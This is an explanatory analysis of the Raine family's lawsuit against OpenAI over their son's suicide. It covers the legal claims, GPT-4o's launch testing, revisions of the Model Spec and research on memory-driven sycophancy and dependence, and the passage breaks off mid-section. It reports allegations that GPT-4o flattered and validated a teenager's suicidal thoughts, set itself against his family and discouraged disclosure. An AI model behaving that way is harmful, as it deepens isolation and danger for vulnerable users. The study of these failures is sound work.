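# Matthew Raine's allegations that GPT-4o's design fostered dependence and validated self-harm

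## The lawsuit, its legal claims and OpenAI's answer

Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who lived with them and his three siblings in Orange County, California. Adam began using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Over the following months he began talking to it about his anxiety and then about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents claim that the chatbot's design was a cause of his death. OpenAI denies this, and the allegations remain unproven. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and people elsewhere can contact a local crisis line or the emergency services.

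Adam's parents filed their first complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, against several OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. In a press release that day, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), lawyers on the case alleged that ChatGPT had validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal plans and helped with them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, though another family had brought a similar one against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous autumn. The judge in that case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Matthew Raine described his son's death to a US Senate panel in September 2025.

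### The allegation as a chain

On 22 October 2025, the Raines filed an amended complaint that replaced the August one. The *First Amended Complaint*, signed by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI rushed a new model to market in May 2024 to get ahead of Google and cut short its safety tests. It alleges that the model had features that made people depend on it, and that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that ChatGPT would stay in conversations about self-harm that it had once refused to have. According to the complaint, ChatGPT affirmed what Adam told it in those conversations, including his suicidal thoughts, and drew him away from his family. The Raines allege that his death resulted from all this and that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

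The chatbot ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the conversations at issue. GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to write a plausible reply. GPT-4o can also take in pictures and sound.

ChatGPT's memory feature stores details about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. Someone who mentions an exam on Monday may get a question about it on Friday. OpenAI turned the feature on by default, and Adam left it on. Anthropomorphic design makes software seem human. The Raines point to first-person speech and to expressions of care such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you".

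Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A warm reply becomes sycophantic when it affirms a belief that is false or that hurts the person who holds it. The Raines allege that GPT-4o replied this way when Adam wrote about wanting to die.

Engagement optimization means designing or training a product so that people use it longer or return more often. The family's lawyers infer this largely from GPT-4o's replies, which they say tended to end with an offer to keep talking, especially when Adam had shared something personal. A friendly assistant might produce the same pattern even if no one at OpenAI had aimed for longer sessions, so internal records of what the company trained the model to do would be stronger evidence than the chats.

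The lawyers also cite round-the-clock availability and a push towards multi-turn conversations, meaning exchanges of many messages. They argue that all these features together produced emotional dependence, which means relying on the chatbot for emotional support in a way that harms the user or displaces other people.

### Seven claims and two tests

The amended complaint has seven causes of action, the legal grounds on which the Raines ask for a judgment:

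1. strict product liability for a design defect;
2. strict product liability for failure to warn;
3. negligence in design;
4. negligence in failing to warn;
5. violation of California's Unfair Competition Law;
6. wrongful death, which covers the parents' own losses;
7. a survival action, which carries forward the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

Under strict liability, a jury judges the product and does not have to decide whether its maker was careful, as it would for negligence. The allegedly hasty launch therefore bears mostly on negligence and punitive damages. A jury could find the design defective even if it decided that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o thoroughly. The Raines must prove causation for every claim about the death. They plead that the design was a "substantial factor" in the death, which is California's usual standard and does not require the design to be the only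 cause.

In the unfair competition claim, Edelson PC argues that OpenAI's practices violated the state's criminal law on encouraging suicide, its licensing rules for psychotherapists and its requirement that a parent usually be involved when a minor receives counselling.

Strict liability also applies only to products, and courts have long been unsure whether software is one. The Raines' lawyers hedge by calling GPT-4o a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". If a court classed ChatGPT as a service, the first two claims could fail, and the case would depend mainly on the negligence claims.

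A design defect is a fault in a product's design rather than in the making of a single unit. California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff needs to satisfy only one. The state's Supreme Court set out both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The Raines say that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him encouragement and instructions for self-harm during a crisis, or expect its safety features to weaken in normal use. On the second point, they can cite OpenAI's blog post from the day of the first filing, which said that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The California Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Soule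 v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where everyday experience gives people a definite idea of how safe a product should be. OpenAI could say that no such common expectation existed for a technology this new. The family could reply that a parent can have a view on what a homework helper should not do without knowing about language models.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The test helps plaintiffs because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were worth the risk. Jurors weigh how grave and how likely the harm was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative.

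The main alternative proposed in the amended complaint is an automatic refusal to discuss suicide and self-harm, which the Raines say OpenAI had already used. Their lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations in the same way that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted material, such as the full text of a recent book. Under negligence, they also propose consistent safety rules, fuller testing before launch, age verification and parental controls.

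The argument for the refusal rule is strong on feasibility, since it is hard for a company to call something it once did impractical. But the amended complaint hardly addresses the risk that a blunt refusal may leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to and no referral. The lawyers also give two dates for the end of the rule. In the factual chapters they place it in May 2024, before Adam's regular use began, but in the design defect claim they place it in February 2025, in the middle of that use.

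OpenAI announced parental controls after the August filing. The Raines call the controls cosmetic but could still cite them in court to support a strict liability claim. California does not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that rule does not apply to strict liability.

Besides damages, the Raines seek an injunction that would require OpenAI to verify ages, obtain parental consent for minors, end conversations about methods of self-harm, notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, warn about psychological dependency and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They also want OpenAI to delete models built from conversations with Adam and other minors where it lacked appropriate safeguards.

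### From recklessness to intent

In August, the core accusation was that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o out without adequate testing. An October amendment changed it to the claim that OpenAI had removed protections on purpose. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary from the family's side, described this as a change of theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The new material came from OpenAI's own published rules, chiefly the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The family's lawyers read two revisions, from May 2024 and February 2025, as deliberate decisions to weaken suicide safeguards for the sake of engagement.

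The difference is roughly that between a manufacturer who never checks whether a machine needs a guard and one who removes the guard because it slows production. The change did not add a cause of action. It matters most for punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can mean an intent to injure, but it also covers despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, and Edelson PC pleads conscious disregard. "Intentional" therefore describes the alleged decision to drop a safeguard, not an alleged wish for a user to die. The published documents can show when the wording changed but not why OpenAI changed it, and the family will probably need internal messages or testimony to establish the reason.

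### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI said the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

That many referrals count seriously against any suggestion that ChatGPT simply encouraged him. They count less against the Raines' claim in the amended complaint that the chatbot might mention a crisis line and then continue the conversation that had called for one. The family also says that it often gave no warning at all. The total doesn't show where in the exchanges the referrals came or what followed them, which is the information needed to assess these claims.

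OpenAI also argued that Adam's risk factors predated his use of ChatGPT. According to the answer, he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The Raines' own amended complaint quotes a message in which he traced such thoughts back to childhood. Under a "substantial factor" standard, an earlier vulnerability does not defeat the claim, but it makes causation harder to prove because a jury has to consider what would probably have happened had the chatbot behaved differently.

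OpenAI also argued that it is not liable because Adam misused ChatGPT, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company said he broke its terms of use. Futurism reported that the alleged violations were using ChatGPT while underage and using it for a forbidden purpose, suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also cited his failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress.

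The misuse defense looks like the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. California expects manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager could foreseeably confide in a chatbot that teenagers use for homework. OpenAI treats getting around the safeguards as a breach by the user, while the parents consider the ease of doing so part of the defect.

OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defense is difficult because GPT-4o wrote the replies at issue. Adam's messages and the training text came from outside OpenAI, but the company would have to persuade a court that the replies count as someone else's content, or that the claims concern something other than the replies.

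In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objected that the original complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The objection is partly fair, since plaintiffs choose their quotations, but OpenAI's count of referrals is also a selection from the same sealed material. On 17 December, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts under seal, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

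Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), he said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, who in Edelson's view had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

### The coordinated proceeding

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate their suits with the Raines'. Coordination puts related cases before one judge, who can manage evidence and common legal questions once, while each case remains a separate suit. The petition describes GPT-4o's features in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a legal blog's post on the coordination order, repeats the petition's count that five of the eight suits involved wrongful death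 claims and two involved minors, Adam and a 17-year-old.

OpenAI supported the petition, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 and recommended San Francisco as the site (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The proceeding is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. Press counts of its cases vary. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) gave ten, but the judge's order lists twelve.

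The immediate effect for the Raines was delay, because Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge was assigned. During the stay, the parties could not bring evidence disputes to the court or litigate challenges to the complaints, but they still had to confer about outstanding evidence requests. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), dated 27 February, OpenAI said that it expected the assignment within days and that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases.

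The group had since grown to 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day by the public broadcaster KQED, still described the families as finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

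## The May 2024 launch, its safety testing and the rules on self-harm

The Raines' account of how ChatGPT became dangerous begins in the spring of 2024, almost a year before Adam's death. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. The lawyers allege that this cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

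### The week of tests

The one-week figure matches a Washington Post report of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol in time for the launch. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Employees complained about the schedule. But the report does not mention Google's event, a longer original timetable or Altman overruling anyone. Edelson PC gives no source for the alleged overruling, which is the most personal accusation against Altman in this part of the case and so far the least supported.

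OpenAI disputed this account at the time. A member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. The Raines' lawyers quote "squeezed" but omit his statement that the week was enough. The team member also said he had agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. Even the employees who objected had expected the model to pass.

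Edelson PC says the launch set off an "immediate exodus" of safety researchers. The Post's reporting only partly supports this. OpenAI announced the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, the day after the launch, but he had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive the previous November. William Saunders, an engineer whom the lawyers quote on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had left in February, so he can't have seen GPT-4o's final tests from inside the company. Jan Leike's resignation supports the family's case better. He left within days of the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", though his own team worked on the dangers of far more advanced AI.

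The bigger difficulty for the Raines is that the hurried tests were for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of the model's testing, describes these tests as covering cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. Testers set GPT-4o hacking puzzles and measured whether it could shift people's political opinions. Two more months of this work would probably have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o answers a lonely 16-year-old. A jury might still infer that a company willing to rush one set of tests would rush others, but that inference is not evidence that OpenAI cut a self-harm test.

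### What else OpenAI tested

According to the system card OpenAI published in August 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers tested versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing for six weeks after it. Jay Edelson therefore oversimplified when he told TIME that OpenAI "did a week of testing instead of months of testing" (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*). The red teamers' topics included self-harm and the risks of a model that seems human. The first ten tested single questions and answers, and later, larger groups held multi-turn conversations.

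This weakens the lawyers' suggestion that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with one-off prompts, but it does not show that anyone tested for what happened to Adam. OpenAI had asked the red teamers to concentrate on the new voice features, and for text it reported no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models. The card also doesn't give the length of the multi-turn conversations. A conversation of ten messages would count as multi-turn, whereas by his parents' account Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day.

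The system card helps the Raines more on dependence. OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It called these cases apparently benign but wanted to study how such effects develop over longer periods. It warned that people might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also wrote that a model that remembers key details about a user creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". The passage does not mention suicide, but OpenAI published it the month before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, so the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen dependence.

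### The fall from 100% to 73.5%

Edelson PC also relies on two GPT-4o test scores from the system card for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o's safety score on self-harm instructions was 100% when testers sent it a single harmful prompt, but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

The same figures appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models OpenAI released in the same week for anyone to download. OpenAI explains there that another language model grades each reply, and the score is the share of replies it does not judge unsafe. The lawyers call this a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but the test measures GPT-4o's replies rather than its ability to recognize such instructions. A score of 73.5% means the grader judged more than one reply in four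 unsafe.

The tests differed in difficulty as well as length. OpenAI built the newer one, Production Benchmarks, because its recent models had nearly perfect scores on the standard test. OpenAI describes the new conversations as "highly multi-turn", closer to real use and less straightforward. It deliberately made them harder and expected lower scores, and every model in the comparison did worse on them.

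| Model | Standard test, self-harm | Production Benchmarks, self-harm instructions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% | 26.5 |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% | 8.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% | 8.5 |

The other three models lost about nine points, so length and difficulty together lowered even a fairly robust model's score by that much. GPT-4o lost about 17 more, which seems to reflect a weakness of its own. This may be partly because it was the only one of the four that does not reason through a problem before answering. Although OpenAI describes the whole set as highly multi-turn, GPT-4o's losses also varied a lot by topic. Its score fell only to 93.9% on sexual content involving minors, but to 63.3% on violent crime. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have to give the model the same request in the first message,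 after 20 messages and after 200. Production Benchmarks does not do this, so nobody can tell from these scores how much of the 26.5-point loss comes from length.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o the scores describe. OpenAI noted in its later system card for GPT-5.4 that its scores for older models came from their latest versions. If it did the same in August 2025, the 73.5% score is for a version released after Adam's death. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4o handled difficult self-harm conversations badly, but poor evidence of what OpenAI knew in May 2024.

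OpenAI's August 2025 admission that safety training may degrade in long exchanges is better evidence about the effect of conversation length. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The family's case about the launch becomes much stronger if OpenAI knew beforehand. If it found out only afterwards, the complaint is about a failure to fix the product or warn people.

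The Raines' lawyers cite the admission as evidence that OpenAI hid a known flaw, but later in the same filing they call the weakening of safeguards "a distraction". They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and that the real cause was OpenAI's removal of a rule against discussing self-harm at all. Both faults could have been present, but the more often ChatGPT failed at the start of a conversation, the less conversation length can explain its failures.

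### Three versions of the rules

The rule that the lawyers have in mind comes from guidelines dated July 2022, the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which OpenAI used in fine-tuning ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, and revised the Spec on 12 February 2025. The main instructions were these:

| Text | A request for harmful content | A user who confides suicidal thoughts |
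|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | No separate instruction in the passage that the Raines cite |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Never encourage or enable self-harm | Let the user feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources when applicable; "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Never encourage or enable self-harm; urge immediate help if danger is imminent | Acknowledge feelings, gently suggest support when appropriate and/or give crisis resources; "never change or quit the conversation" |

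The 2022 text is narrower than the ban on "any discussion of suicide or self-harm" that Edelson PC takes it to be. It tells trainers that the assistant should refuse requests for inappropriate content, and it defines the self-harm category as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless has not requested such content. "Depicts" is a broad word, and a cautious trainer might have applied the refusal to almost anything on the subject. But elsewhere the guidelines distinguish a grave topic from a harmful request. Fortune (2023) reported that, if asked about genocide, ChatGPT was not to argue for it in its own voice but could describe the arguments of historical figures. The 2022 text clearly called for refusing a request for suicide methods. Old chat records could be better evidence than the guidelines of whether ChatGPT also refused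 to talk to people who confided in it.

In both later texts, OpenAI still told the model to refuse requests for self-harm methods. In an example from the *Model Spec* (2024), a user asks about methods, and the approved reply declines and turns to the person's difficulties. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a "rule", which users and outside developers cannot override, while the instruction to stay in the conversation is a "default", which they can. The family's *News Alert* on *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) gets this ranking backwards, calling staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouragement a "secondary" one.

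The *News Alert* also claims that OpenAI downgraded the ban in February 2025 to an instruction to take care. In that revision, however, OpenAI (2025) gave the ban its own section and the highest level of authority. The lawyers are right that the revision's list of "disallowed content" does not include suicide, but the May 2024 rules had no such list, and they also dealt with self-harm in a separate rule.

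A narrower criticism of the February text is better supported. In May 2024 the model was to "encourage them to seek support". Nine months later it was to "gently encourage users to consider seeking additional support", and only when appropriate, while the instruction that it "should not" quit the conversation became "never". OpenAI also added sample phrases for acknowledging feelings and praising a user's strength. Its approved reply to a question about self-harm methods now ended with an offer to listen if the user wanted to talk more. This sample suggests that the similar offers in Adam's chats, which the Raines cite as proof of engagement optimization, were intended behavior. It doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

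Edelson told TIME that the rules contradict each other, since the model had to keep the conversation going without encouraging self-harm. The two requirements are logically compatible. Crisis counsellors meet both, and OpenAI included an example in which the assistant responds warmly to a suicidal user and gives two crisis contacts. The practical worry is more serious, because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, and it told the model not to end conversations about self-harm, where a failure would do the most harm.

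The lawyers also argue that GPT-4o had to "assume best intentions" and could not ask users what they meant. The May 2024 Spec did tell the model to assume good intentions, but it also told it to ask clarifying questions when a request was very unclear. The February 2025 revision comes closer to the alleged ban. In a comment on a question about a bomb, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should not ask questions to decide whether to refuse. But the same revision told the model to take context and a user's history into account, which makes it hard to accept that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to ignore months of warning signs.

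### Whether a chatbot should refuse to talk

In September 2025, according to Edelson PC, a group of clinicians published an open letter recommending an immediate reply to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, and direct them to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line. OpenAI had rejected a similar reply in both versions of the Spec, which include among their bad answers one that begins "I am not a therapist" and sends the user to a hotline.

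The letter does not quite support the Raines' demand for the 2022 rule, because the clinicians' message includes a referral, which a blunt refusal lacks.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT should continue conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space" and guide people towards friends, family or a professional. More than 170 clinicians advised the company on safer replies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, and expert reviewers found 52% fewer undesired replies on suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians did not necessarily all oppose a refusal rule, but the result suggests that OpenAI could make these conversations considerably safer without ending them, which matters to the legal question of a safer alternative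 design. It also suggests that GPT-4o had plenty of room for improvement.

OpenAI has not gone back to a general refusal. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that dangerous requests call for "refusal or safe completion", replacing "refusal or extra caution". A safe completion gives as much of an answer as is safe. OpenAI has since described training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation, so that it can refuse a request that would look harmless on its own, calm the situation and guide the user to support. This middle position, in which ChatGPT refuses the request but keeps talking to the person, depends on the model reading the whole conversation correctly, which the Raines allege GPT-4o failed to do.

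### From the launch to Adam's conversations

Publishing a new rule doesn't immediately change a model, so the lawyers' claim that OpenAI removed a rule five days before GPT-4o appeared needs internal records to support it. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it meant the document to guide people who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards the replies people prefer. In the May 2024 text, OpenAI said it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts came from documents already used in training. The instruction to stay in the conversation may have been one of those older parts, in which case OpenAI had dropped any blanket refusal before the date the lawyers give. Otherwise, the instruction reached the model at some unknown time after the launch.

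The same uncertainty affects the February revision. The *News Alert* on *Raine v. OpenAI* states that in January 2025 Adam had a few dozen chats a day, of which 1.6% contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, of which 17% contained it. Such chats therefore rose from at most about one a day to about 50, and the family's lawyers attribute this rise to the new rules. But a deepening crisis could have produced the same rise without any change in the rules, and OpenAI wrote in February that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Data on other users would be better evidence. The lawyers would have a strong argument if self-harm conversations lengthened across many accounts soon after a particular update. They allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in such conversations after May 2024, but they plead this "on information and belief", which means they expect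 to prove it later.

The launch is even further removed. Adam began regular use four months after it, and OpenAI kept updating the model in the meantime. The haste could have mattered only if longer testing would have found the fault and OpenAI would have fixed it in a way that lasted until the following spring. The tests would have needed simulated users, including teenagers, whose messages grew darker over weeks with memory switched on. Testers would have had to check whether the model began to agree with hopeless statements and whether it returned to the subject after giving a hotline number.

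OpenAI later built such tests. It made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing in October 2025, and added simulated extended conversations about self-harm and reliance before launching GPT-5.3 Instant. In an October 2025 addendum on GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the August version scored 50.7% on emotional reliance and the October version 97.6%. The low starting score is unsurprising because OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models handled badly, but the improvement took less than two months. GPT-4o was on the market for eleven months before Adam died. The Raines would do better to ask why OpenAI ran no such test in that time, even though it had called for more study in its own system card, than to focus on one week in May.

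That would also make their two accusations easier to reconcile. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC says both that the rushed timetable "forced" OpenAI to write contradictory rules and that OpenAI "strategically eliminated" the refusal rule to increase engagement. The same sentence in the Spec can hardly be both a drafting mistake and a strategy, but OpenAI could have deliberately chosen to keep ChatGPT in these conversations and then neglected to test how they went. The February revision fits this version best, because OpenAI had nine months to reconsider the instruction not to quit and made the wording stronger, with no launch deadline to explain the change.

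## How memory, simulated empathy and agreement are said to create dependence

The instruction to stay in a conversation about self-harm only matters once a user has started one. The Raines say Adam confided in a chatbot he used for homework because of GPT-4o's memory, its caring tone and its readiness to agree. Their argument requires that each feature changes what the chatbot writes and that the changed replies make people dependent. Researchers have better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

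### Memory

A language model keeps nothing between conversations, so ChatGPT's memory works by saving notes. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) found that OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio", which saves any text the model sends to it. ChatGPT then adds the saved notes to the model's input in later conversations. Users can ask ChatGPT to save something, or it can save details unprompted. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users can read the notes, delete them or switch the feature off, but deleting a chat does not delete the notes that came from it.

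OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users on 13 February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, although Edelson PC says that the company introduced it "through GPT-4o". The feature therefore can't have originated in that model's hurried launch. It matters more for Adam's case that all free and Plus users could have memory by 5 September 2024, the same month he began using ChatGPT regularly.

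OpenAI extended memory to all of a user's past chats on 10 April 2025, the day before Adam died. He had a paid account and may have received the update before he died, but it can't explain months of growing attachment, so the Raines' case on memory has to depend on the saved notes.

Edelson PC alleges that GPT-4o built "a comprehensive psychiatric profile" of Adam from those notes and used it to keep him engaged. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from noting sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user asked. The list of notes should largely settle whether GPT-4o built such a profile. The lawyers say the memory system recorded Adam's age, 16, and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". The note about the lifeline looks like the sort OpenAI said it wanted to avoid, but it is much less than a psychiatric profile. The lawyers also claim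 that GPT-4o ignored months of warning signs, which could be consistent with its having used a profile if the notes shaped its tone but not its handling of risk.

Several teams have since tested whether memory makes models more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from each of 38 US college students and compared the personal advice models gave with and without a memory profile of the student. With the profile, overly affirming advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

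Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason for this in *Recalling Too Well*. They simulated users who voiced a mistaken belief in one conversation, then put a related question to the model. GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions when it could see the whole earlier chat, and on 41.2% when it had notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The researchers mainly blame the note-taking, which keeps what the user believes and drops the assistant's objections. Most of the effect went away when the simulated user accepted a correction. This suggests the problem would persist with a teenager who never takes back what he has written about himself, though none of these studies tested GPT-4o with ChatGPT's own memory.

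The content of a long conversation may matter more than its length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a trial of six models, with more than 80,000 runs, in which longer context reliably increased sycophancy only in the smaller models, while context full of agreement had a much larger effect. By that logic, months of validating replies would increase sycophancy more than months of conversation about geometry.

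More agreeable replies don't necessarily make people dependent, and current evidence links memory more closely to sycophancy than to dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some were randomly given a version that could draw on their earlier chats. They noticed the difference and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but memory had mostly no measurable effect on them.

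### Simulated empathy

GPT-4o could write "I'm here for you" and was in fact available around the clock, which no friend or parent could match. Edelson PC says that Adam's sessions often ran past 2 a.m., and quotes ChatGPT promising to be there with the "same voice, same stillness, always ready".

The more serious allegation is that the chatbot presented itself as closer to Adam than his family was. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. The lawyers also say it discouraged him from letting his family find a sign of what he was considering. If the transcripts confirm this, these replies go well beyond warmth, because a chatbot could have used the same gentle tone to suggest that he talk to his brother.

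GPT-4o often reminded other users of the value of human connection. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that it did so in about 23% of its text messages to the average participant. GPT-4o therefore probably did not generally displace other people, at least in short chats with adults.

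A caring style appeals to teenagers. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two conversations about being ignored in a school project. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but said that AI has no feelings. Of the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the caring version and 14% the plainer one. The children rated the caring version higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and trust (3.95 against 3.64), but not significantly higher for helpfulness.

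The children who preferred it had more anxiety and, according to their parents, poorer family relationships than those who preferred the plain version. That fits the Raines' claim that the design affects vulnerable users most. But the children only read two short transcripts, so the experiment measured attraction rather than dependence, which takes longer to develop.

Kirk and colleagues followed people for a month. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder by degrees. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale, reliance by just under 3, and the wish for AI companionship by nearly 6. The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was only slightly less warm than that. Participants found the warm versions more engaging at first, but most of this advantage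 faded over the month while their sadness at parting grew. By the end, warmth had made no difference to their mental health.

The OpenAI and MIT trial is closer to the case because it used GPT-4o, but its results give the Raines less support. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, so the extra time may not have been the cause. At a given level of use, participants with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than those who typed. People told to discuss personal matters scored 0.06 points lower than those who could talk about anything.

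These differences are small, and a pleasant voice is different from a written promise always to be there. Still, they are evidence against a simple rule that more human-like software creates more dependence. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show how the effects of a month of using GPT-4o compare with not using one at all.

### Agreement

Anyone who comforts a distressed person accepts something that person has said. Good crisis support accepts the person's feelings, but not a belief that nothing will improve or a plan based on that belief. A counsellor might accept a feeling by saying "It makes sense that you're exhausted." Saying "You're right that nothing will improve" accepts the belief, and helping the person act on it accepts the plan.

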